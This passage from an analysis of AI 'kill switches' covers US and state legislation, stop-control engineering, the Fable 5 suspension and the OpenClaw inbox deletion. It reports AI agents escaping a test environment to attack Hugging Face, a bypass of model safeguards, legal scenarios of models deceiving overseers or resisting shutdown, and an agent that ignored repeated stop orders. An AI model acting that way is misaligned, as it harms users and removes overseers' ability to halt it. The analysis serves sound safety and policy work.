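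The compromise that followed, SB 53, became law in 2025. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements. Under both laws, developers must report a model that deceives them to subvert their controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. Neither law gives the officials who receive the report the power to interrupt the model.

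### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The bill would apply to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power at cloud prices. It would cover companies that operate such a system, or build one into their own product, offer it to others as a service, and earn at least $500 million a year from it. A large software firm that sells a product built on another company's model could therefore be covered, but a hospital that only uses the product would not be.

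Within 90 days of enactment, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to issue a rule requiring these companies to "maintain a technical capability" to do four things:

- stop inference, which means running the trained model to produce output;
- end users' access;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use;
- shut the system down.

Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists cutting a system's computing power and disabling individual capabilities among the abilities companies would have to maintain. Under the bill's text, the Secretary must consider requiring these milder measures, along with moving dependent services to a backup, but does not have to require them.

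The bill would not require anyone to test the shutdown in advance. The Secretary would publish voluntary standards, and officials would check compliance by audit or inspection after a company confirmed that it had carried out an order. Another clause weakens the requirement further, because a technical defect that leads to a violation does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A company could apparently learn during an emergency that its shutdown mechanism was broken, repair it three weeks later, and escape a penalty for the defect.

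The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind is unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The definition also covers interference with a lawful instruction to shut down, a system's concealment of its actions from a monitor, and any "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. This last category is so broad that many ordinary failures by agents might fit, and the main restraint would be that an order must be proportionate to the incident.

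The definition excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing", so it may not cover the incident that prompted the bill, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. The bill describes red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion no longer applied once the agents had escaped theirs. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and the drafters should add a definition.

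The company would carry out the order, because the bill gives officials no direct access to its servers. It would have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and its operating data, notify users where practicable, and confirm completion "as soon as practicable". It could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. Failing to comply could cost it up to $20 million a day. These provisions would give users and bystanders no control.

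As of 5 October 2026, the bill-tracking site PolicyRisk listed eleven cosponsors, two of them Republicans, and no roll-call votes. The bill lapses when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

A second House bill, the Frontier Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Because the trigger is a risk, the secretary could act earlier than the AI Kill Switch Act would allow, but the bill is aimed at development and may do little about an agent that a customer is already running.

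### California's order and recommendations

Newsom returned to the idea after the summer's incidents. On 18 September he signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which required state agencies to recommend changes to the law by 16 November. The agencies had to consider requiring a "kill switch" for the most capable models. An independent verification organisation, a body the state certifies to assess AI systems, would have to keep checking that the switch works. The order did not itself require companies to install anything.

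Repeated independent checks would improve on the AI Kill Switch Act, because a shutdown that once worked may fail after the software changes. But a verifier who only watched an expert issue the command would learn little about how accessible the shutdown is in practice.

The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends that the state be able to halt a model immediately when there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes the proposed limits on that power. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and rescind the order once the imminent danger had passed. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it in court and seek an injunction. The state's emergency services office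 would then investigate what had happened.

Developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down in an emergency, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. They would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident.

CalMatters describes the state's power as applying when a company refuses to act. Saxena, in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, reports that it also applies when the developer cannot contain the system. The state can overcome a refusal with an order and a fine, but ordering a developer to stop a model it can no longer stop achieves nothing. The state would need to direct the order at someone else, such as the company that runs the servers.

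The recommendations have no legal force. On 23 November Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation and wanted it passed within 30 days, before he left office. Legislators were due back on 7 December. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January. The proposal may therefore survive even if legislators miss Newsom's deadline.

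| Provision | Status | Must a stop exist? | Must it work? | Who must be able to reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | Applies from late 2027 or 2028 | Yes | Yes, ending in a "safe state" | Assigned overseers; no time limit |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | Applies from late 2027 or 2028 | Relies on Article 14 | No separate rule | No separate rule; the deployer must suspend use |
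| Korea, Informatization Act, Article 60 | In force | Recommended only | No rule | No rule; officials may require activation |
| Vietnam, AI law, Article 12 | In force | Implied by the duty to suspend | No rule | No rule |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Yes | Yes, "promptly" | Developer and some cluster operators |
| AI Kill Switch Act | House bill; no vote by early October 2026 | Yes | Implied; no advance test | The company, on its own initiative or under orders |
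| California recommendations | Not binding, November 2026 | Yes | Developer must demonstrate it | Developer, with state power to order a halt |

### The dispute over a government power to stop AI

Lieu argues that his bill is needed because AI companies have no legal duty to maintain a way to shut down their own systems, even as those systems begin to carry out financial transactions or control transport. Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026) also quotes Moran, who presents the bill as stewardship and says that AI "is going to keep advancing, and it should". A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu argues that developers who can monitor and stop their agents will be able to sell them for higher-stakes work. That is plausible for customers such as banks, but if it were true of every developer, there would be less need for legislation.

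Opponents argue that a compulsory shutdown mechanism would itself be a security weakness. The CyberScoop opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* compares it with an encryption chip that the US government promoted in the 1990s, which had a built-in way for officials to read messages. The comparison is only partly fair, because the Clipper Chip depended on government access to keys, whereas this bill leaves the controls with the company, and developers can already switch off the servers they run. The objection is stronger against a single remote command that stops everything, because an attacker who stole it could cut off every hospital and utility that relied on the model. A regulator could reduce that danger by requiring separate controls for separate services.

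Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, find it dangerously unclear who would trigger a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act addresses these questions by naming an official, four actions and a set of incidents. It is weakest on justification, since a "loss-of-control scenario" could mean a catastrophe or an agent that misunderstood its instructions. California's proposed standard of compelling evidence is stricter, but officials might struggle to meet it in the first hour of an incident, when most of the evidence is on the developer's computers.

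The government can already intervene without a new law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argues that this revealed an enormous power with no coherent standard for its use, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). A statute that defined the trigger for a halt and included a right of appeal could limit officials' power as well as grant it.

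Perez's broader criticism is that the laws now in force leave open who stops a system, on what evidence, and when it may run again. The EU AI Act, for instance, divides the power to halt among the overseer, the deployer, the provider and the market authority. It specifies whom they should notify but doesn't require any of them to confirm that the system has stopped. Most of the evidence comes from the company whose product is in question, even though a bank or hospital may notice the harm first. No law in his survey settles who may authorise a restart, or on what evidence.

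The American proposals address some of this. The AI Kill Switch Act would require confirmation that a company had carried out the order, and California's recommendations would end an order once the imminent danger had passed. Perez would go further by letting an agency issue emergency orders to cloud companies, model-hosting services and the gateways that carry an agent's requests to its tools. Each order would identify the activity to be stopped, give reasons, set conditions for resuming and expire after a short period unless renewed. These orders would help when the developer has lost control of its system, if the cloud company could distinguish the agent's work from everything else on its machines.

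## Deciding what the stop must cover and what stopping costs

Before an AI system goes into use, the designer of its halt control has to decide which parts the control must stop. Otherwise, nobody can judge whether a person stopped an agent in time.

The designer should start from a specific harm, because an engineer can't trace a description as vague as "the agent misbehaves" back to its causes. Suppose the harm is that the agent pays refunds to customers who aren't owed them. A payment service sends the money, a credential gives access to that service, a program holds the credential, and a scheduler may restart the program after someone ends it. The halt has to deal with all of these. If the harm is instead that the agent reveals one customer's address to another, the halt has to close the chat, because cutting off the payment service wouldn't prevent it.

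The specification also needs an end state that somebody else can check, unlike "the agent is safe". For example, an inspector can check that no refund leaves the company's account after the halt and that staff have a list of the refunds in progress.

### One stop or several

For machines, ISO's default is that each emergency stop has the whole machine as its span of control. The clauses that IDEC reproduces allow an exception where, for example, stopping all the linked machinery could create new hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily. A manufacturer that divides a machine into several spans must then meet these conditions:

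- people can identify each span from the instructions and at the button itself;
- people can readily connect each button with the hazard it deals with;
- pressing a button doesn't add to the danger in any span;
- pressing a button in one span doesn't prevent an emergency stop in another.

A company could follow the same rule by giving its staff one control that stops the whole agent and another that stops only refunds. Labelling the controls is easy, but meeting the condition about added danger is harder. Perez points out that an agent that loses one tool may retry, use a different tool or send the task through another channel. An agent without its refund tool might start handing out gift vouchers, which cost the company just as much. A partial stop can also halt one part of a system that another part relies on. If one agent approves payments and another checks them for fraud, halting only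 the checker increases the risk of fraud.

Stopping the whole system is therefore the right default for agents too. A person who sees something going wrong seldom knows which part is at fault, and doesn't need to know if the control stops everything. Partial controls are worth adding for faults that staff can recognise, provided the control that stops everything remains available beside them.

### Three ways to stop

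The electrical standard IEC 60204-1 divides stops into three categories. A category 0 stop removes power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled stop and then removes power. A category 2 stop brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

The difference matters even on an escalator. Perez reports that escalators on Washington's transit system ordinarily halt with a "glide stop", which brings the steps gently to rest within 60 inches (1.5 metres). An emergency stop acts at once and can injure riders, a risk worth taking when someone is caught in the steps.

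None of these categories was written for software, but each has a reasonable equivalent.

| Category | On a machine | On an agent | What may be left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off immediately | A separate control ends the program and its subordinate agents and revokes their credentials at once | Half-finished work, such as a refund paid but not recorded; tasks that outside services hold |
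| 1 | Controlled stop, then power goes off | The program takes no new work, finishes or reverses its current step, and cancels what it has scheduled; then it loses its credentials | Messages and payments that other companies have already accepted |
| 2 | Controlled stop, power stays on | The program pauses at the next safe point and keeps its memory and credentials | A system that can resume, and can do harm if the pause fails |

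Scheduled tasks are easy to miss because they aren't running when someone checks. An agent may have scheduled an email on Monday for Friday, and the mail service will send it whether or not the agent still exists. If the designer makes the agent schedule everything through one program, the halt control can clear that program's queue, and nobody has to search a dozen services.

*Subordinate agents* are agents that another agent launches to do part of its work. They may run on other machines under their own credentials, so they can keep working after the main program is stopped. A designer can tie their credentials to the main agent's, so that revoking the main agent's credentials also revokes theirs.

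No category of stop can undo an instruction that an outside system has already carried out. Perez proposes a delay between an instruction and its irreversible effect. A bank could hold a transfer before settlement, a storage service could keep deleted files recoverable, and a mail program could hold messages for release. He would limit these delays to actions harmful enough to justify them, with exceptions where waiting is itself dangerous. For many agents, a short hold on outgoing payments may do more good than a faster stop button, because it also lets people cancel payments sent in the minutes before anyone noticed a problem.

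Category 0 suits harms that grow within seconds, and category 1 suits work that is dangerous to leave half done. A controlled stop needs a deadline, because a program that has crashed or fails to comply could otherwise delay the stop indefinitely. If the program hasn't finished winding down after, say, twenty seconds, a separate control should cut it off. Category 2 is useful for investigating odd behaviour because it preserves the agent's working memory, but it also leaves the credentials live, so it is a poor choice when someone suspects an intruder is directing the agent.

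### Shutting down in order

Operators can't simply switch off a chemical plant, because the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control. If the coolant pumps stop while a reaction continues, for example, the vessel keeps heating up. According to Perez, an abrupt halt can cause a runaway reaction, burst equipment or release toxic gas, which are the events the shutdown was meant to prevent.

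Engineers therefore work out the order in advance and build it into several layers. First, an operator responds to an alarm. If a measurement still crosses its limit, sensors and controllers automatically close valves and bring the plant to a defined safe state. Relief valves and physical containment handle what the automatic shutdown fails to stop. Often, losing power or a control signal also moves the process towards the safe state, so a broken wire causes a shutdown instead of preventing one.

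A designer can copy that last feature with credentials that expire every few minutes unless a separate program renews them. If the connection to the halt control breaks, the agent soon loses its access. This works only where stopping is safe. An agent that adjusts drug doses on a ward, for example, needs somebody to take over before it stops.

The order of steps also matters when halting an agent. Staff who revoke the credentials first may lock themselves out of the only account that can cancel the agent's scheduled tasks. If they end the subordinate agents first, the main agent may treat this as a fault and start replacements. A sensible sequence is to block new tasks and new agents, end the main program and then its subordinates, empty the scheduler, freeze outgoing payments and messages, and revoke the credentials last. The activity log should already be somewhere the agent can't write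 to. If money is going out every second, staff should revoke the credentials first and accept that the rest of the shutdown will be messier.

Some orders to stop also set out the sequence for stopping. When the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX with immediate effect in March 2019, after two crashes, it let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing. Preventing an aircraft from taking off again does not by itself put it in a safe state while it is still flying.

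A halt can also appear complete and fail later. In July 2013 an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. He applied too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters followed railway instructions and shut it down. Air then leaked from the brakes, and the train rolled into the town and derailed, killing 47 people.

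The specification should therefore state how long the safe state will last and what it depends on. A frozen payment queue is safe only until the payment company releases or cancels the payments under its own rules. The designer also has to ask what the halted system leaves undone. Perez imagines an agent that diverts electricity from desalination plants to its own computing. Halting the agent ends the diversion, but the plants take days to recover and the population has no other water in the meantime, so the halt hardly counts as a safe state unless water is supplied too.

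### When the holder can't afford to stop

An off-switch is not practically accessible if using it would cause a greater loss than its holder can bear, even if it is a button on their desk. Simple arithmetic shows how this happens. Let *p* be the probability that a warning is genuine, *H* the loss that stopping would then prevent, and *C* the loss that stopping would cause. Someone who weighs only these will stop the system when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C*/*H*.

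Suppose a retailer would lose £20,000 by halting its agent for a day, and a genuine fault would cause £500,000 of damage. It should halt the agent once it thinks the warning has more than a 4% chance of being genuine. But if customers would bear most of the damage and the retailer only £40,000, it serves its own interest by waiting until the chance exceeds 50%. If its share were below £20,000, it would lose money by stopping even when certain of the fault. People rarely do this sum, and in an emergency they won't know the numbers, but the incentive to delay is still real. Perez likewise warns that whoever profits from a system's operation may have no incentive to interrupt it.

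A regulator can increase the company's share of *H* by making it answerable for more of the harm. The designer can help mainly by lowering *C*. If a substitute service cuts the cost of the day's halt to £2,000, the retailer that bears only £40,000 of the damage has reason to stop when the probability of harm reaches 5% instead of 50%. It can then act on an early, uncertain warning, when a halt does the most good.

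The harm from stopping an AI system depends on how long it stays off. Mondaq, a publisher of legal articles, gives the example of an accountancy practice whose agent takes on new clients, runs the compliance checks and sends out the engagement terms. The practice might tolerate losing the agent for a few days, but losing it for weeks or months could be disastrous. A specification should therefore include both how quickly the system must stop and how long the business can manage without it.

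How much a stop covers also affects its cost. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the US Department of the Interior suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the order because the department had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed, but the department soon issued another order with the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Some of that damage outlasted the suspension, so *C* can keep growing after the AI system restarts.

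### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026 shows what happens when a company has a way to stop its models but no narrow way to do it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Two days later, Amazon told US officials that its researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards.

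Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source at Anthropic who said the government telephoned at 1 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without details. The models were still running when the deadline passed. An official told Axios that the administration had already spent hours that morning trying to persuade the company to withdraw the latest model. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* says the effort took around 24 hours and quotes an official who described "begging them for hours". The accounts are compatible if the 90 minutes came at the end of a longer argument.

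The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. The order required Anthropic to suspend access to both models for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's employees. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable. Those four and a half hours don't show how fast Anthropic can switch off a model, because its executives were still talking to officials for part of that time.

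The order didn't cover American users, but they lost access too. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Internet addresses wouldn't have helped, since they show a user's location at best, and the order covered foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't cut off only the people the order covered, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Its other models stayed available.

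A stop can be limited to one class of users only if the system already records who belongs to that class. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises developers and their customers to evaluate whether they need controls that establish users' nationality. Such controls would make a narrower stop possible, but they would require collecting nationality data from an enormous number of people to prepare for an order that may never come. Sorting customers by organisation or type of use would be cheaper, less intrusive and, for most faults, more useful.

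Both sides could defend how they weighed the danger against the disruption of stopping the model. Anthropic considered the bypass minor and objected to recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people over it. It later reported that several less capable models could find the same software flaws. On the company's estimate of the danger, the disruption from a voluntary withdrawal far outweighed the benefit. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. A prepared way to block one kind of request while keeping the rest of the service running might have been an option both sides could accept.

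Anthropic restored access in stages. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July (also reported in Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), with access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms to follow. Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that screens requests. By the company's account, the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding, so some of the disruption to users continued after the stop ended.

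*The Once and Future Fable 2*, a commentary on the episode, concludes that people should work out in advance how to take down a model, because otherwise they may do it haphazardly and destructively. The June suspension supports that advice.

### Fallback systems and the case against blunt shutdowns

A fallback makes stopping less harmful by letting essential work continue. Suppose many companies use a developer's newest model to watch for intrusions, and the developer receives credible reports that copies of the model are helping an attacker. With a fallback, the developer can send those companies' requests to an older model already tested for the task, while the companies put human analysts on duty. Without a fallback, the developer has to choose between letting a suspect model keep guarding the companies and leaving them unprotected.

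Regulators could require such fallbacks, as they do with backup power for hospitals. Companies left to themselves will probably spend too little on fallbacks, because a fallback costs money every year, sits idle most of the time, and protects many people who are customers of neither the developer nor the deployer. Perez would require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a defined minimum of service whenever an AI system is interrupted, enough to triage patients, authorise payments or maintain the water supply. This minimum would differ by sector and be well below normal service, which keeps the requirement affordable. He finds no such duty in existing continuity law or in the AI laws he surveyed.

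In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio raises the serious objection that a kill switch could disrupt dependent workflows overnight and cause economic harm if officials or companies trigger it too aggressively or without clear standards. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security adds that smaller firms are more exposed because they are likely to depend on the same few models and have less money for alternatives.

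Contracts make this worse. Anthropic's standard terms, as quoted by Mondaq, let the company suspend a service when providing it becomes unlawful, and they exclude liability for the customer's losses. When customers bear most of the cost of stopping, the developer's own *C* is too low, so it may stop a system more readily than it should. The retailer in the earlier example had the opposite problem, because other people bore the harm of carrying on.

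The objection is convincing against a single switch with no preparation behind it, but much weaker against stopping in general, because a dangerous system that nobody dares to halt also threatens the services that depend on it. Switches that each stop less, together with tested fallbacks, meet most of the objection, and some of that work falls to the deployer. ITPro cites a survey by the software company Kiteworks in which 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals lacked a tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks sells security products, which is a reason for some caution about the figure. A firm that can't halt its own agent has to rely on the developer's switch, which will usually stop far more than the firm needs to stop.

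Fallbacks have weaknesses too. An older model from the same developer may share the fault that caused the halt. It may also be worse at the job, and an attacker who knows this could provoke a halt to face the weaker defence. A second route to the same model is not a fallback. During the June suspension, a customer who had planned to reach Fable through a different cloud platform would have found it unavailable there too. A customer who had tested an older Anthropic model could have carried on. Mondaq suggests preparing another supplier, traditional software or manual work. Manual work is the most independent option, but staff who haven't done a job for two years may no longer be able to do it.

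Developers and deployers should share the duty. A developer can centrally redirect millions of requests to another model, but it doesn't know what each customer does with the answers. Only the hospital can decide how its wards will manage without any model.

### A specification for a customer-service agent

Suppose a retailer's agent answers customers by chat and email, changes delivery addresses and pays refunds of up to £200. At busy times it starts subordinate agents. The figures below are invented, and a real retailer would have to calculate its own from its order volumes and losses.

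| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Harms to stop | Refunds to people with no claim to them; parcels sent to a wrong or fraudulent address; one customer's details shown to another |
| Full stop | Halts the main agent, all subordinate agents, the scheduler, and the agent's access to chat, email, orders and payments |
| Partial stop | "Stop refunds" blocks refunds, vouchers and store credit together; the full stop still works after someone has used it |
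| Type of stop | Controlled stop (category 1) by default. After 20 seconds a separate control ends every program and revokes every credential. An immediate stop (category 0) is available for suspected intruders |
| Order | Block new tasks and new agents; end the main agent, then its subordinates; empty the scheduler; freeze payments and outgoing email; revoke credentials |
| Actions held before they become final | Refunds wait 30 minutes before going to the bank; emails wait 2 minutes; orders with a changed address wait 1 hour before dispatch |
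| Safe state | No agent is running or able to restart. No held refund, email or parcel leaves without a staff member's approval. Staff have a list of unfinished cases |
| How long it lasts | At least 72 hours without attention; held refunds neither go out nor lapse in that time |
| Records | The activity log is on a separate system that the agent can't change |
| Fallback | Within 10 minutes, the chat page shows a telephone number. Staff handle a quarter of the normal volume, taking fraud and unsafe products first. An older model may answer questions about opening hours but has no access to orders or payments |
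| Cost of stopping | £2,000 a day with the fallback and £20,000 without it. The retailer has accepted the lower figure in advance, so nobody has to justify it during an incident |
| Restart | Staff find the cause first, then restore chat, address changes and refunds in that order, checking each before the next |

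## Checking that someone can reach and operate the control in time

A designer who has specified what the stop must cover still has to check that a person can use it before the harm occurs. In the retailer's specification, every program ends within about 20 seconds of someone pressing the button. But those 20 seconds begin only after somebody has noticed a problem, decided to act and got to the button. Five periods therefore have to fit within the time budget:

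- *notice*: from the first sign of trouble until a person who can act on it sees it;
- *decide*: until that person resolves to stop the system;
- *reach*: until they have the control in front of them, which may mean walking to a computer or unlocking a phone and logging in;
- *operate*: until they have finished using the control;
- *halt*: until the system stops doing harm.

If *B* is the time budget, the requirement is:

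*t*(notice) + *t*(decide) + *t*(reach) + *t*(operate) + *t*(halt) ≤ *B*

When harm builds up at a steady rate, *B* is the largest acceptable harm divided by that rate. If an agent deletes two emails a second and its owner can accept losing at most 50, *B* is 25 seconds.

The total time is the sum of the time each step takes, so saving a second of walking helps as much as saving a second in the software. The total also includes any time lost on a control that fails, which is left out of an estimate that assumes the first attempt will work.

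Some harms leave almost no time to intervene. An agent that posts a confidential file on a public website may have done most of the damage before anyone could notice, and a stop that a person operates afterwards cannot prevent that damage.

### The same sum for a machine

Machine designers do a similar calculation when they position a *light curtain*, a row of beams that stops a machine when a hand breaks one of them. If the curtain is too close to the blade, the hand reaches the blade before it stops. A separate ISO standard, ISO 13855 (third edition, 2024), requires safeguards to detect a person's approach in time and defines the *separation distance* as the minimum distance that keeps the person from reaching the hazard before it ends.

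Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a manufacturer of safety equipment, gives the formula in the 2024 edition:

*S* = (*K* × *T*) + *D*<sub>DS</sub> + *Z*

*S* is the separation distance in millimetres. *K* is the speed at which the person approaches, 2,000 millimetres a second for a reaching arm or 1,600 for someone walking. *T* is the time from when the safeguard reacts until the machine is safe. *D*<sub>DS</sub> allows for how far a hand can get past the safeguard before the safeguard reacts, and *Z* allows for things such as measurement error and worn brakes.

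Suppose a machine takes 0.3 seconds to stop and both allowances are zero. At arm speed, the curtain would have to be 600 millimetres from the blade. Because this is more than 500 millimetres, the designer may use walking speed instead. That gives 480 millimetres, which must be rounded up to 500. If the machine took one second to stop, the curtain would have to be 1.6 metres away at walking speed.

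The formula has no term for the time a person takes to notice a hazard and decide to act, because the curtain triggers the stop as soon as a hand breaks a beam. Machine designers can therefore work with times of tenths of a second. A halt control that depends on a person needs many times longer for the same hazard.

*T* is also a worst-case value. According to Pilz, designers take the highest of ten measurements, or add a tolerance if they calculate *T* instead. Adding up five average times for a halt control gives a total that real users will often exceed. If the required distance doesn't fit the workshop, ISO requires a change to the design, such as a different safeguard or a modified machine. The design of an AI system that overruns its time budget should also change, because recording the shortfall in a risk register doesn't help anyone stop the system sooner.

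The speeds in ISO's calculation need more care because they describe a person moving towards the danger, so the designer has to allow for fast people. The standard excludes running, jumping and falling, and it applies to people aged 14 and over. With a halt control, the person is moving towards the stop, so the designer has to allow for slow people. A speed of 1.6 metres a second, like the pace implied by the eyewash rule, is too fast for many people in a ward or a care home.

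### The OpenClaw inbox

The best-known case of someone failing to reach a control in time happened in a home in February 2026. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was trying out OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to their accounts. (Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend.) She ran the agent on a Mac mini, a small desktop computer, and gave it instructions from her phone.

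In posts that the developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog (Willison, 2026), Yue wrote that she asked the agent to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to." The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was far larger.

Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains how the inbox's size contributed to the deletions. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*, and the emails shared that window with Yue's instructions. When the window filled, the program replaced earlier text with a shorter version, a process called *compaction*. Yue said that her instruction to wait was lost when this happened. The agent still had the task of clearing the inbox and began deleting emails.

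Her screenshot shows four messages to the agent. At 6:00 p.m. she asked what was going on, and at 6:01 she told it not to do that. At 6:02 she told it to stop and do nothing, and at 6:03 she repeated the order in capitals with the agent's name. The agent kept issuing commands throughout, including one to discard everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of emails to keep. The times show only whole minutes, so she spent between two and four minutes messaging from her phone. Then she ran to the Mac mini, "like I was defusing a bomb," as she put it.

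She ended the programs there by hand. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her telling the agent afterwards that she couldn't stop it until she had killed all the processes on the host, the computer it ran on. The agent apologised and, according to Tom's Hardware, wrote her rule into a file that survives compaction.

Almost all of this comes from Yue. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes the explanation about compaction to her and says the agent tried to delete her emails. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* says it deleted hundreds, but an AI system wrote that summary, so it is weak evidence for the number. PC Gamer raised the possibility that none of it was real, partly because Yue never sent the word "stop" on its own, which another user said would have aborted the agent's work.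 The account is still reasonably credible, because Yue had little to gain from a story that embarrassed her and she called the episode a "rookie mistake". If sending "stop" on its own would have worked, she had a usable control and didn't recognise it.

### Which seconds to save

The figures in this example are assumed, and they are more favourable to the owner than the real ones. Suppose that in a case like this she takes 20 seconds to notice and decide, spends 15 seconds sending phone messages that have no effect, walks 40 metres to the computer in 25 seconds, and takes 15 seconds to end the process, which stops the agent at once. The total is 75 seconds, so at two deletions a second she loses 150 emails.

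The next table changes one thing at a time, except in its last row.

| Change | Total time | Emails lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75 s | 150 |
| An alert halves the time to notice and decide | 65 s | 130 |
| A desktop shortcut ends the process in 2 s | 62 s | 124 |
| She ignores the phone and goes straight to the computer | 60 s | 120 |
| The computer is 5 m away | 53 s | 106 |
| The phone has a stop that works, after the same 15 s | 35 s | 70 |
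| Working phone stop and alert together | 25 s | 50 |

A working stop control on the phone saves the most time, 40 seconds, because it removes both the walk and the work at the computer. Moving the computer closer saves the second most. The desktop shortcut is easy to build but saves only 13 seconds, because the owner still has to get to the desk.

An owner who can tolerate losing 50 emails has 25 seconds to stop the system. Only the design in the last row meets that limit, and it takes the full 25 seconds. That design also fails under ISO's practice of using the worst measurement, because she will sometimes be slower. In the original design, the walk alone uses up all 25 seconds.

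The ranking depends on the times, so a designer should measure them before choosing. Yue's phone messages took closer to three minutes than 15 seconds. Using three minutes in the first row raises the total to 240 seconds and the loss to 480 emails. Going straight to the computer then saves three minutes instead of 15 seconds, and a phone stop that worked on the first attempt would save nearly three and a half minutes.

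A control that appears to work but doesn't can delay a shutdown more than having no control there at all. ISO's rule on unplugged pendants addresses this danger. If an app can't confirm a halt within a few seconds, it should display that the halt is unconfirmed and show where the other control is.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

People sitting beside the equipment can still take far too long to stop it. Knight Capital, an American firm that bought and sold shares for other brokers, accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares in 2012. On 1 August that year, its automated order router, SMARS, malfunctioned. According to the US stock-market regulator's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013), the router sent millions of orders in about 45 minutes while processing 212 small customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million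 per minute.

The fault arose because a technician installing an update missed one of the router's eight servers. That server still held a disused function, which a setting in the new orders switched on. The function no longer counted the shares already bought or sold, so it kept sending orders after each customer's request had been met.

From about 8:01, before the market opened at 9:30, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that named the router and an error. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. By the definition above, the time available to respond started at 8:01, so almost an hour and a half of it had passed before Knight lost any money.

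Senior staff saw a large position building up when the market opened. But the monitoring screen didn't display the limits, so viewers had to memorize them, and its reports fell behind when trading was heavy. The account holding the position collected trades from several sources, which made it hard to tell where the position came from.

Knight's staff then tried to find and fix the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. This made the problem worse because those servers still held the old function, and incoming orders now triggered it there as well.

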